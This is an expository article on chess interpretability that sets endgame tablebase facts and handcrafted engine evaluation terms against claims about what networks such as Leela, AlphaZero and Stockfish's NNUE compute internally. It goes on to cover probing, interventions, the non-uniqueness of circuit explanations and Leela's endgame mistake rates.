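# Ground truth about chess and ground truth about what a chess network computes

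## What can be known exactly about a chess position, and what a claim about a network says

Chess interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks that play chess. It is part of interpretability, which studies trained networks of every kind, including language models and image classifiers. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the millions of numbers inside such a network, so its design doesn't show how it arrives at an output. Chess has an advantage over most other subjects because a computer can supply exactly correct facts about a very large number of positions. Researchers turn these facts into labels and test claims about a network against them.

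In one chess position, White has a king on f6 and a rook on g1, Black has a king on h8, and it is White's move. Letters stand for the columns of the board, called files, and numbers for the rows, called ranks. The rook controls the g-file, which confines the Black king to the h-file. Two statements one could make about this position are "White mates in two moves" and "the network plays its king to f7 because it computes that the Black king is confined".

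Anyone can check the mate by hand. White plays king to f7, Black's only legal reply is king to h7, and White mates with rook to h1. No White move mates immediately, so the shortest mate takes exactly two moves. Of White's 21 legal moves, 19 keep the win, though only king to f7 mates in two. The other two are rook moves that only draw. On g8 the Black king can capture the rook, and on g7 the rook leaves Black with no legal move but not in check, which is stalemate. Computers have sorted the moves this way for every position with these three pieces, and anyone can look up the results.

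The statement about the network cannot be checked by looking it up. The claim is that some internal quantity tracks how much room the Black king has, and that this quantity causes the move. A network might well play king to f7 without such a quantity. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, points out that a stored table with one row for every position already counts as a neural network. Such a network would play this endgame perfectly, but nothing inside it would represent how confined the Black king is.

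"White mates in two" is a position label, a value that the position alone determines. The sentence with "because" in it is a claim about the computation, that is, about which internal quantities a network forms and how they lead to its output. Position labels come from endgame tablebases, the rules of chess, and scoring functions that engine programmers wrote by hand.

### Endgame tablebases

An endgame tablebase is a database that holds the result under perfect play for every position a given small set of pieces can form. A program builds it by retrograde analysis, starting from finished games and working backwards. Richard Bellman proposed this method in 1965, and Thomas Ströhlein applied it to six small endgames, including king and rook against king, in a 1970 doctoral thesis.

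For king and rook against king, the program first lists every arrangement of the pieces. Rotating and reflecting the board brings one king onto one of ten squares. The other king then has at most 60 squares and the rook at most 62, which makes at most 37,200 arrangements. The program considers each arrangement twice, once with White to move and once with Black to move. It first marks the positions in which Black is in checkmate, such as White king f7, rook h1, Black king h7. Then it marks every position from which White can move into one of those. If the rook is on g1 instead and White is to move, White mates in one ply (a ply is a move by one side). Next, it marks the positions with Black to move in which every legal move leads to a position already marked. If the Black king is on h8, with the White king on f7 and the rook on g1, Black's only move is king to h7, so this is mate in two ply.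 If the White king is instead on f6 and White is to move, it is mate in three ply, or two White moves. The program keeps working backward in this way until a pass adds no new marks. Any position still unmarked is a draw.

A capture or promotion leads to a position in another table. If Black takes the rook, only the two kings remain, which is always a draw. Programmers therefore have to build the tables in order, starting with those that have the fewest pieces and, among tables with the same number of pieces, the fewest pawns. Afterwards, a separate program usually checks that each entry is consistent with the entries one ply away.

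Garrido Merchán built the king-and-rook table from scratch in order to test networks against it, and checked it against an independent count of the positions and against the longest distance to mate that Ströhlein had established, sixteen moves. The notation in that paper is a convenient way to say what a good move is. Let v(s) be the value of position s to the side to move, with +1 for a forced win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a forced loss, and let T(s, a) be the position that move a leads to. A move gives nothing away exactly when

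−v(T(s, a)) = v(s).

The minus sign is there because the opponent is to move in the new position. In the example, v(s) is +1, and 19 of the 21 moves satisfy the equation.

Most tables store more than the result, since a player who picks any winning move each turn may never actually win. There are three common measures of distance. Depth to mate counts the moves to checkmate. Depth to conversion counts the moves to checkmate or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win. Depth to zeroing counts the moves to checkmate or to a capture or pawn move that keeps the win. All three agree on the example, where White has no pawn to push and nothing to capture, but they can differ in other positions. A capture that wins a rook may have the smallest depth to conversion and still delay mate by a move. So the result of a position is a fact, whereas the label "best move" depends on which distance the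 table minimises.

The last measure gets its odd name from the fifty-move rule. A player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side (100 plies) without a capture or a pawn move, either of which resets the count to zero. If 98 such plies had already passed in the example, White's king move would make 99 and Black's reply 100, and Black could claim a draw one ply before mate. The result therefore depends on the count as well as the board, and a label that respects the rule needs both. Besides win, draw and loss, Syzygy, the most widely used set of tables, has verdicts for "cursed wins" and "blessed losses", which the rule turns into draws. The difference is large in long endgames. With seven pieces there is a forced mate in 549 moves. Marc Bourzutschky, who has worked through the eight-piece endgames without pawns, found a longest solution of 584 moves, according to ChessBase's *8 piece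 endgame tablebases first findings and interview*.

By 2005, programmers had finished tables for all endgames with up to six pieces, kings included. In 2012, a supercomputer in Moscow produced distance-to-mate tables for seven pieces, which take up about 140 terabytes. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free seven-piece set, the Syzygy tables, in 2018, as revoof announced on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The set covers about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions in 18.4 terabytes.

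There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ positions with eight pieces, almost a hundred times as many as with seven, and tables cover only some of them. Lichess' *Op1* describes tables that Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas put online in 2025. They cover positions where a White and a Black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote unless somebody captures. This restriction saves a great deal of work because quiet moves and promotions by other pawns stay within the set, and every capture leads to a seven-piece position that the older tables already cover. The set makes up only 1.3 per cent of legal eight-piece positions but includes about half of the eight-piece endings that people and engines reach in games. The tables take up 63 tebibytes. Lichess says that full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

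In May 2026, De Man, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, released a program that can in principle build eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware. He then released the first two tables it had made, both for endgames that hardly ever occur, one of them four knights against two rooks. A full set needs 2,520 tables and takes up between 1.5 and 2 petabytes, and nobody has yet offered to host the files. He does not expect the full set before the end of 2030, though in later posts he is more hopeful about computing time and guesses 12.5 days for one of the largest pawnless tables.

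That excludes most of chess. A game begins with 32 pieces, and in a middlegame position nobody knows the result under perfect play unless a forced win is short enough for a search to find. The rules still supply exact labels for these positions, such as whether a king is in check, which squares a rook attacks, and whether a given move is mate. For labels that depend more on judgement, researchers have turned to the programmers of chess engines.

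### Handcrafted terms, and two senses of "exact"

A handcrafted evaluation term is a function, written by engine programmers, that scores one aspect of a position, such as king safety or piece mobility. A classical engine adds up its terms and uses the total to evaluate the positions where its search stops. In 2020 the source code of Stockfish, a free engine that has dominated computer chess for years, still contained many such terms, including one for positions where the weaker side has only a king. That term rewards the stronger side for driving that king to the edge of the board and bringing the two kings together.

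The term is the sum of two parts and can be calculated by hand. Let f be the distance of the lone king from the nearest side edge of the board and r its distance from the nearest top or bottom edge. The edge part is 90 − (7f²/2 + 7r²/2), with each fraction rounded down. A king on h8 has f = r = 0 and scores 90, the maximum. The other part is 140 − 20d, where d is the number of king steps between the two kings. A king on f6 is two steps from h8, so this part is 100 and the whole term is 190. The code then adds the value of the rook and a large constant for positions it treats as certain wins.

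After the best move, king to f7, the kings are still two steps apart and the term is still 190. It is also 190 after king to g6, although White then needs three moves to mate instead of two. The number is exact, but it doesn't distinguish the quicker win from the slower one, so the engine had to do that by searching. A comment above the edge function in the code gives its value on the central squares as 27, but rounding makes it 28. If the term is used as a label, 28 is correct, because the code defines the term and there is no independent fact for the code to get wrong.

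A tablebase entry is exact in another sense. It is true of the game of chess. If two programs disagree about whether a position is a win under the same rules, at least one of them has a bug, and that makes independent checking worthwhile: syzygy reports that the statistics of the second eight-piece table match those Bourzutschky had generated separately. (A little convention creeps in even here. The table includes positions in which two knights give check at once, which no legal game can produce, and de Man left them in partly so that the two sets of figures would stay comparable.)

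Two king-safety functions can disagree even if neither has a bug. GNU's *Evaluation function*, a page of the GNU Chess manual, describes king safety as a penalty for missing pawn shelter, combined with where the king stands. Stockfish's 2020 code also weighted the pieces attacking the area around the king, at 81 for a knight, 52 for a bishop, 44 for a rook and 10 for a queen. A king behind three unmoved pawns, with a knight and a rook attacking the area around it, could be safe by the GNU description and in danger by Stockfish's. Chess Programming Wiki's *Little Chess Evaluation Compendium* (2010) uses round numbers, awarding 10 points for each free square a piece can move to and 25 for having both bishops. The unit of the total is also a choice. Before release 15.1, a Stockfish evaluation of +1 stood for the value of one pawn, but it now expresses a likelihood of winning.

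Some of the functions mix facts about the game with the programmers' choices. To score king and pawn against king, the same Stockfish code looks up the position in a small built-in table of wins and draws. The result from the table is true of the game, but the programmers chose how many points to add to it. For rook and pawn against rook, the code uses a list of drawn patterns, and the programmers say in a comment beside it that the function "is far from perfect".

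Stockfish no longer uses any of this. In August 2020, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced that a small neural network could now evaluate positions. In a test of 60,000 fast games, the network added about 93 points of Elo, the rating scale of competitive chess, on which a lead of 100 points means scoring roughly 64 per cent. Stockfish 12 made the network the default but kept the classical evaluation. For some time, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*, the engine used the network when material was fairly balanced and the handcrafted terms otherwise.

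Sources differ slightly on when Stockfish dropped its handcrafted evaluation. The same wiki article ties the removal to release 16, in 2023, while the notes to release 16.1 list it among that release's own changes. A Lichess forum page, *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow ie chess interpretation before compression*, quotes the project's documentation, which dates the deletion to August 2023 and rates the old evaluation about 250 Elo points below the new one. The developers probably deleted it between the two releases, making 16.1 the first release without it.

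So researchers who want to use these terms as labels have to take them from an old version and say which one. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used those of Stockfish 8, including material, mobility, threats, space and king safety, and wrote 116 more functions for things like forks, pins and pawn structure. They call any function from the network's input to a number a "concept". This covers both "has both bishops", which is indisputably 1 or 0, and the king-safety score of one release of one engine. If a network's activations match that score, the network has something in common with Stockfish 8, but however precise the score is, the match doesn't establish whether the network has anything in common with what a grandmaster means by a safe king.

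### The networks

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its input is a stack of 8 × 8 grids that show the current position, the seven before it, castling rights, and counters, including the fifty-move count. In the version that McGrath and colleagues studied, the input passes through twenty layers, each producing 16,384 numbers, and then to two output heads. The policy head gives a probability for every move, and the value head gives the expected result. During play, a tree search uses both heads to choose which continuations to explore. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search.

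Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine with the same design. Its newer networks are transformers, like today's language models, and process the board's 64 squares much as a language model processes words. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examine one with 15 layers and 24 attention heads per layer (the components that carry information from one square to another). Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe a design of this family that added over 100 Elo points to Leela's strength. Because each square has its own set of activations, a researcher can examine what information the network stores about a single square, such as h7.

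Stockfish's network is called NNUE, short for efficiently updatable neural network. After a typical move, the engine has to recompute only parts of it. The network outputs an evaluation but no move probabilities. Its developers trained it on evaluations of millions of positions searched to moderate depth. The only looking ahead that Stockfish is known to do happens in the search around the network.

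The Maia models aim instead to predict the move that a human player of a given rating will make, including blunders. The first Maia was a set of networks, one for each band of ratings, while Maia-2 is a single network with a skill setting. Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues built on the Chessformer design, correctly predicts the move played in 57.1 per cent of test positions. For these networks, a move that throws away a tablebase win may be a correct prediction, so disagreeing with the tablebase's label no longer counts as a mistake, even though the label is still exact.

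The last group is language models trained on game records. Allie, for example, has 355 million parameters and processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as other language models process text. Its input doesn't include the board, so if its activations represent the position, the model must have computed it from the moves.

### Four claims

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a position label from those activations. A learned feature is a direction or unit found by a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, which are auxiliary networks that represent activations with a few active components from a large set. An intervention is a deliberate change that researchers make to activations or weights to see how the output changes.

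A researcher can use these tools to try to support four different claims about the inside of the network, each stronger than the one before. In the rook endgame, let the label be the number of files the rook leaves to the Black king, which is one when the rook is on the g-file and three when it is on the e-file.

The weakest claim is that the output agrees with the label. The value head might rate positions higher as the files run out, or the policy head might prefer moves that the tablebase lists as winning. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) makes comparisons with tablebases. Testing such a claim doesn't require examining the network's internals, and the stored table itself would pass the test perfectly.

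The label may also be encoded, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations on positions outside the probe's training set. The simplest probe computes w·z + b, where z is the list of activations and the weights w and the constant b are fixed by training. If the result is near one for rooks on the g-file and near three for rooks on the e-file across many new positions, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple formula can extract. McGrath and colleagues, whose probes recover many of the Stockfish terms, state that their method measures correlation and cannot show causation. The rest of the network might not use the information that the probe recovers.

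Saying that the network uses the encoded quantity means that changing the quantity changes the output. A researcher could test this by altering the activations to represent three free files instead of one, changing as little else as possible, and checking whether the network still plays king to f7. The word "because" in the statement about the network is justified only if the output depends on the quantity in this way.

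The strongest claim is that the network reaches its output by a stated algorithm. For example, the algorithm might count the files left to the Black king after each legal move, discard moves that lose the rook or give stalemate, and choose from the rest the move that leaves the fewest files and brings the kings closest together. Establishing such a claim requires finding every step in the network, showing that the steps feed into each other as described, and ruling out that something else determines the move. This is easy in one case, when someone has set the weights from the algorithm, as in the networks that Garrido Merchán had language models write number by number from the rules of a game.

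Evidence for a stronger claim about a network does not always establish the weaker ones. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela ranked the correct move first at some intermediate layer but chose a different move at the output. A probe could still read later moves of the correct line from the activations, and intervening on those activations still changed the probability of the correct first move. The network therefore encoded the solution and used it, in the sense that the interventions affected its output, even though it played a different move.

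## Theory: why facts about positions do not settle what a network computes

A position label is a function of the position x alone, c = g(x). A network's output is also a function of x, but the network computes it in steps, turning x into activations h and then h into an output. Comparing the output with a label tests the overall function from x to the output but not the steps, because different steps can compute the same function.

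Two people who count the pawns on a board will get the same total even if one counts file by file and the other rank by rank. One has to look at their running totals to tell who used which method. A probe does something similar by comparing the label with the network's activations instead of its output, but this helps less than one might hope.

### Information that was already on the board

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For activations h and a label c it is

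I(h; c) = H(c) − H(c | h),

where H(c) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(c | h) is what remains once h is known. Suppose a label is true of exactly half the positions in a collection, so that H(c) is one bit. Anyone who has the position can work out the label, which means that H(c | x) = 0 and I(x; c) is the full bit. The network computes h from x alone. By the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, such a step can lose information about c but cannot create any:

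I(h; c) ≤ I(x; c).

A probe that recovers king safety from a network's tenth layer finds information that was already in the board position. The same is true of a probe on Allie, because the moves of a game determine where the pieces stand.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) drew this conclusion for the language model BERT and grammatical labels such as "noun". If BERT gives different activations to different sentences, as it almost certainly does, its activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. Pimentel and colleagues also argued against the usual preference for simple probes. They reasoned that a probe's mistakes can only make the estimate of I(h; c) too low, so a researcher who wants to know the amount of information should use the most accurate probe available. BERT gave a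 higher estimate for parts of speech than a control without context in only five of the eleven languages they tested.

What does change from layer to layer is how easy a label is to read. Take positions in which each side has one bishop, and let the label be whether the bishops stand on squares of opposite colours. A linear probe on the raw board gives each bishop's square a score and adds the two scores. Light–light and dark–dark together use the same four scores as light–dark and dark–light, so the average total is the same for both pairs. No threshold can then put the first pair on one side and the second on the other. The linear probe fails, although the board contains the answer. If a later layer has a unit for "opposite colours", the same kind of probe succeeds at once, and it's fair to say that the network made the label easier to read. (A wide layer with random weights often does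 this too, which is one reason why probes need controls.)

Pimentel and colleagues did not formally define "ease of extraction". *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines it by measuring what a learner can extract from a limited number of examples. Processing can increase this kind of information, so a layer can add to it. But the increase is measured for the learner that the researcher chose as a probe, and the network's next layer may not use what that probe extracts easily.

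### Two networks that no position can tell apart

A small example shows how little we can learn from labels about what a network computes. Let m be material, the value of White's pieces minus the value of Black's, and let k be a score for the safety of White's king. Networks A and B each have two units in their last hidden layer, and each outputs a weighted sum of the two.

| | Network A | Network B |
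|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | (m, k) | (m + k, k) |
| Output weights | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Output | m | (m + k) − k = m |
| Position with m = 3, k = 2 | (3, 2), output 3 | (5, 2), output 3 |
| Second unit set to zero | (3, 0), output 3 | (5, 0), output 5 |

Both networks output m on every position, so comparing their evaluations won't distinguish them, even across all legal chess positions. King safety is perfectly decodable from both, since the second unit is k. A researcher with only labels, outputs and probes would have to describe the two networks identically. The intervention in the last row distinguishes them, because A stays at 3 while B moves to 5.

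B uses king safety and A doesn't, by the definition of "used" given earlier, but B's output never depends on how safe the king is. If White moves a pawn away from the king, k falls and m stays the same, so both of B's units fall by the same amount and the output doesn't change. King safety reaches the output by two routes, with weights of +1 and −1, which cancel. Setting the second unit to zero removes one route and leaves the other. The altered activations, (5, 0), are the ones B would have in a position with material 5 and king safety 0, and 5 is the correct output for that position.

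"B uses king safety" is therefore true if it means that the number in the second unit affects the output, but false if it means that making the king less safe would change the evaluation. Anyone who makes such a claim needs to state what they changed and what they held fixed.

The result of an intervention also depends on which value the researcher puts in. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as it answered two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But the margin hardly changed when Yavuz gave the twelve selected neurons the values they take on other capital questions. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical deviation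 of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing them removed a near-constant that the answer depends on, and there was no sign that this constant helped the model tell one capital from another. A unit labelled "king safety" could pass a zeroing test for the same reason.

### How many explanations fit a small network

Someone built A and B to make a point, and trained networks might be better behaved. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. (The bishop label is an XOR, since it is true when exactly one of the two bishops stands on a dark square.)

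One way to explain such a network is to start from its wiring. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 got every answer right. They then interpreted the units of each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR, keeping only interpretations that fitted the activations throughout. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total across the 85 circuits.

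The other way starts from an algorithm and tests whether the network implements it. XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and there are 56 such formulas with the gates and depth that Méloux and colleagues allowed. The test is called an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on two inputs and copy the activations that supposedly hold an intermediate result from one run into the other. The output should then match what the algorithm would give with that result swapped. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, at a total of 159 different placements in the same network.

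Many of these explanations are probably near-duplicates, such as two circuits that differ by a connection neither of them needs, but duplication can't explain why two algorithms pass the same causal test. The problem also doesn't go away as networks grow. When the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

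A transplant also requires a map that shows which activations stand for which intermediate result. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every network passes the test for every algorithm that gives the same outputs. They also obtained perfect scores on the test from language models with random weights, using a task those models can't do. The task was indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The test is informative only if researchers restrict the map, and most require it to be linear.

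Even a linear map changes the conclusion about network B. Subtracting B's second unit from its first gives m, and the second unit is already k, so B's hidden values can be rewritten as the same pair (m, k) that A uses. Setting k to zero in that pair and converting back gives hidden values of (3, 0) instead of (5, 0), and the output stays at 3. So B uses king safety if the researcher changes one unit at a time, but not if the researcher changes k within the pair (m, k). Position labels can't decide between these two interventions, because k is the same function of the board in both. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how the network stores quantities, and evidence for that assumption has to come from the network.

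### Non-uniqueness in language models

In 2026 several groups looked for the same problem in language models. None of them studied a chess network, but the language models are trained transformers, like the newer Leela networks, and are far larger than the XOR networks.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2, a fairly small language model, for a circuit that could do indirect object identification by itself, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and both preferred the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections. Across twenty such searches, the circuits shared just eleven. Chen and colleagues also proved that alternatives with little overlap must exist if the model behaves roughly linearly near its normal activations. The output is then a sum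 of contributions from many connections, and there are so many possible subsets that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same total. A small difference in the total doesn't change which name the model prefers, as long as it prefers the right one by a large enough margin.

These searches required only that the right name score higher than the wrong one. With a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared this requirement with a stricter one, matching the model's probabilities for its entire vocabulary. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 per cent under the looser requirement and 34 per cent under the stricter one. A stricter comparison of outputs therefore seems to leave fewer candidate circuits, though still more than one. This is a reason to match a chess network's probabilities for all legal moves, not just the move it chooses.

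Circuits with different wiring may still compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The task was to continue a repeated sequence (after A B C D A B C, the answer is D), using symbols that ranged from very common to rare. The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rare symbols were larger. But connections found only for one band also helped on the others, and transplanting activations between bands did no damage. To check that their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests did find a difference in those models. They concluded that a difference in wiring is not enough to show a difference in mechanism.

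*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) disputes that such circuits are interchangeable. Mahale searched GPT-2 for name-completion circuits under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many parts it involves. Of these combinations, 7,561 gave a circuit. Two of those chosen at random led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. One of the two most common statements placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the other placed it in the late layers. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, and the rate fell to 27.1 per cent when size was held fixed and left out of the statements.

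Mahale's evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable is that they were right about different examples and agreed hardly more than their accuracy alone would produce. The smallest circuits were right only about 51 per cent of the time, roughly what guessing between the two names would give, so they are poor candidates for explaining how the task is done. But agreement beyond chance was just as low among large circuits that were right about 95 per cent of the time. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a different task and different models, so both findings could be correct.

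The number of explanations that survive may also depend on how close the decision was. In another experiment, Yavuz asked three small language models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying in the activations of twelve neurons from the simpler question "who is the main character?" often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had favoured its answer only slightly, but in 4 of the 13 where it had favoured it strongly. Yavuz chose the dividing line between slight and strong after seeing some of the data, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds for chess networks, the network's move will be easiest to change when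 two moves are nearly equal, but its cause will also be hardest to identify in those positions.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may use different mechanisms for different examples of the same task, and that a circuit which reproduces the model's behaviour well can be a mixture of them. A chess label such as "there is a fork" covers knight forks, pawn forks and queen forks, and a network may not treat them alike.

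### The program that wanted its queen out

Daniel Dennett raised a version of this problem for chess programs long before anyone probed a neural network. He did so in a review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975), which argued that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like representations in the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* recounts that Dennett had heard a designer of chess programs complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett pointed out that none of the program's many levels of explicit representation contained anything that meant "I should get my queen out early".

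Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, worked out several ways in which a program could come to play like this:

- It has a general rule for bringing out its highest-rated piece under certain conditions, and these conditions usually arise early.
- It considers the least valuable pieces first and goes on to the next only if it finds no acceptable move. Its scoring rewards aggression, which few early moves offer, so it soon reaches the queen.
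- It has poor tactics for controlling the centre. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights, and as Cummins observes, bringing out the queen is then really the opponent's goal.
- It contains a direct instruction to bring the queen out early. It executes this instruction but never represents it as something it could reason about.

The designer's remark is true of all four programs, and so is any label that records how soon the queen leaves its starting square. More games would distinguish some of the programs, since one with poor tactics might not bring its queen out early against opponents too weak to exploit its mistakes. But even an accurate description of play that is useful for winning is not enough to tell which of the four is running.

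According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual reply on Fodor's behalf is to distinguish the data a program manipulates, which have to be explicit, from the rules for manipulating them, which can be built in. This distinction matters for probes too. A probe reads activations, which are roughly the network's data, whereas a built-in rule would be in the weights and need not appear as an activation. So if a probe finds no trace of "queen out early", the designer may still be right about the play. If it does find the label, it may only have found a record of where the queen is.

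### Size, unseen positions and levels of description

One might object that real chess networks are too small for the most extreme alternative, a stored table. At four bytes per parameter, Allie's 355 million parameters take up about 1.4 gigabytes. The seven-piece Syzygy tables are about 13,000 times as large, even when compressed, and they cover only a small fraction of chess positions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) adapts a test from Dennett to cases like this. A pattern in data is real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts them much better than chance. By this standard, a network that is too small to store the list but plays well across the whole of chess must have learned real patterns.

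The objection works against lookup in full games, but not in small endgames such as king and rook against king, where a network can hold the whole table. Size doesn't distinguish A from B either, since they have the same number of units and weights.

If a network also succeeds on positions outside its training set, more explanations can be ruled out. In the rook endgame, the label is the number of files left to the Black king. Suppose the king was always to the right of the rook in training. The network could then have learned to subtract the number of the rook's file from eight, which correctly gives one for the g-file and three for the e-file. But with the rook on the g-file and the king on the b-file, the king has six files and the shortcut still gives one. Correct answers on a few such positions are enough to rule out the shortcut. Training a network on more tasks may also exclude explanations.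 Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, although the decline stopped being significant beyond four. But new positions can't exclude an explanation unless its answers differ from the network's on some position. The XOR network's task has only four combinations of inputs, and all 85 circuits gave the right answer on every one.

A more radical response is to accept that many explanations exist and deny that this is a problem. Méloux and colleagues, who take this view seriously, note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities and make the same predictions. They also note that an explanation may be good enough if it helps people predict and control a system. Explanations of the same network can also differ with the level of description. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*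 (2026) reports that circuits made of large components, such as whole attention heads, are similar across examples but not specific to a task, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

This seems right for explanations that agree about what every intervention would do, but it can't reconcile explanations that disagree, as Mahale's early-layer and late-layer statements appear to. For network B, "the evaluation ignores king safety" correctly predicts that the output will stay at 3 when White moves the pawns in front of the king. "The second unit has no effect" predicts that the output will also stay at 3 when a researcher sets that unit to zero, but the output rises to 5.

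## Comparing a network's moves and evaluations with endgame tablebases

In a small endgame, researchers can run a network on every position and compare each move with the tablebase. Haque, Wei and Müller did this for Leela Chess Zero in nine endgames in *On the Road to Perfection?* (2022).

### Leela in nine endgames

They took two networks from the same training run, a snapshot after only 60 updates from random play and the run's best network up to May 2021. They first recorded the move the policy head gave the highest probability, without any search. Then they recorded the move Leela chose after a tree search of 400 simulations, each of which evaluates roughly one more position.

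They define a mistake as a move that worsens the result under perfect play, from a win to a draw or loss, or from a draw to a loss, so a slow win is not a mistake. They left out positions where every legal move leads to the same result. Haque (2021) extended the searches to 1,600 simulations in a master's thesis also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*. The table gives the number of mistakes.

| Endgame (besides the kings) | Positions | Early network, no search | Strong network, no search | Strong, 400 simulations | Strong, 1,600 simulations |
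|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn v. nothing | 8,596 | 390 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v. nothing | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook v. nothing | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v. queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen v. rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook v. rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn v. pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn v. queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
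| Pawn v. rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

Across the six four-piece endgames, the early network erred in 10 per cent of positions and the strong one in 0.23 per cent. Searching with 400 simulations cut the strong network's error rate to 0.0035 per cent. Haque also tested a random sample of 830,716 positions with queen and rook against queen, where the strong network erred in 1.86 per cent without search and 0.03 per cent with 1,600 simulations. The rate without search is about eight times the four-piece rate, but Haque chose this endgame partly for its difficulty, so the extra piece may not account for all of the increase.

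Haque sorted the positions by distance, defined for a won position as the number of plies to mate, and for a drawn one as the number of plies to mate after the losing move that holds out longest. The policy head's error rate was highest at distances where the endgame has few positions, even when the distance was short. In the longest win with queen and rook against queen, which takes 131 plies, its first choice was correct. With search, the remaining mistakes in the four-piece endgames all came at long distances. Rare positions in an endgame are presumably also rare in training games, which would explain the policy head's errors, but Haque did not count how often they occurred in training.

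The two output heads sometimes disagreed. In one position where each side has a queen, the side to move can win by checking from g1 but only draw by checking from a1. The policy head gave a1 a slightly higher probability, 10.7 per cent against 9.7 per cent for g1. The value head rated the position after the g1 check at 0.35 and the position after the a1 check at 0.01, on a scale from −1 to +1. The search therefore settled on g1 after a few simulations.

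Search can also temporarily override a correct choice by the policy head. With a White king on a3 and pawn on d2, a Black king on b1 and pawn on g7, and White to move, pushing the pawn to d4 wins and moving the king to b3 draws. After the push, both pawns promote, and White's new queen wins Black's with a series of checks. The policy head narrowly favoured the push, but the value head rated the early positions of this line as close to drawn. The search therefore chose the king move until about 2,700 simulations, when it was deep enough to find the win. In a five-piece position, Leela had the right move for the first 36 simulations, then chose drawing moves until simulation 80,187.

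### Later measurements

The most recent count of this kind may still be the one that Sadmine and colleagues made in 2023, with Stockfish 15.1 and a newer version of Leela. It covered 17 endgames with three to five pieces. Leela's network made mistakes in 1.32 per cent of won positions and 1.07 per cent of drawn ones, and Stockfish's in 1.47 and 1.67 per cent. (The comparison calls both sets of moves "policy", although Stockfish's network outputs only an evaluation.)

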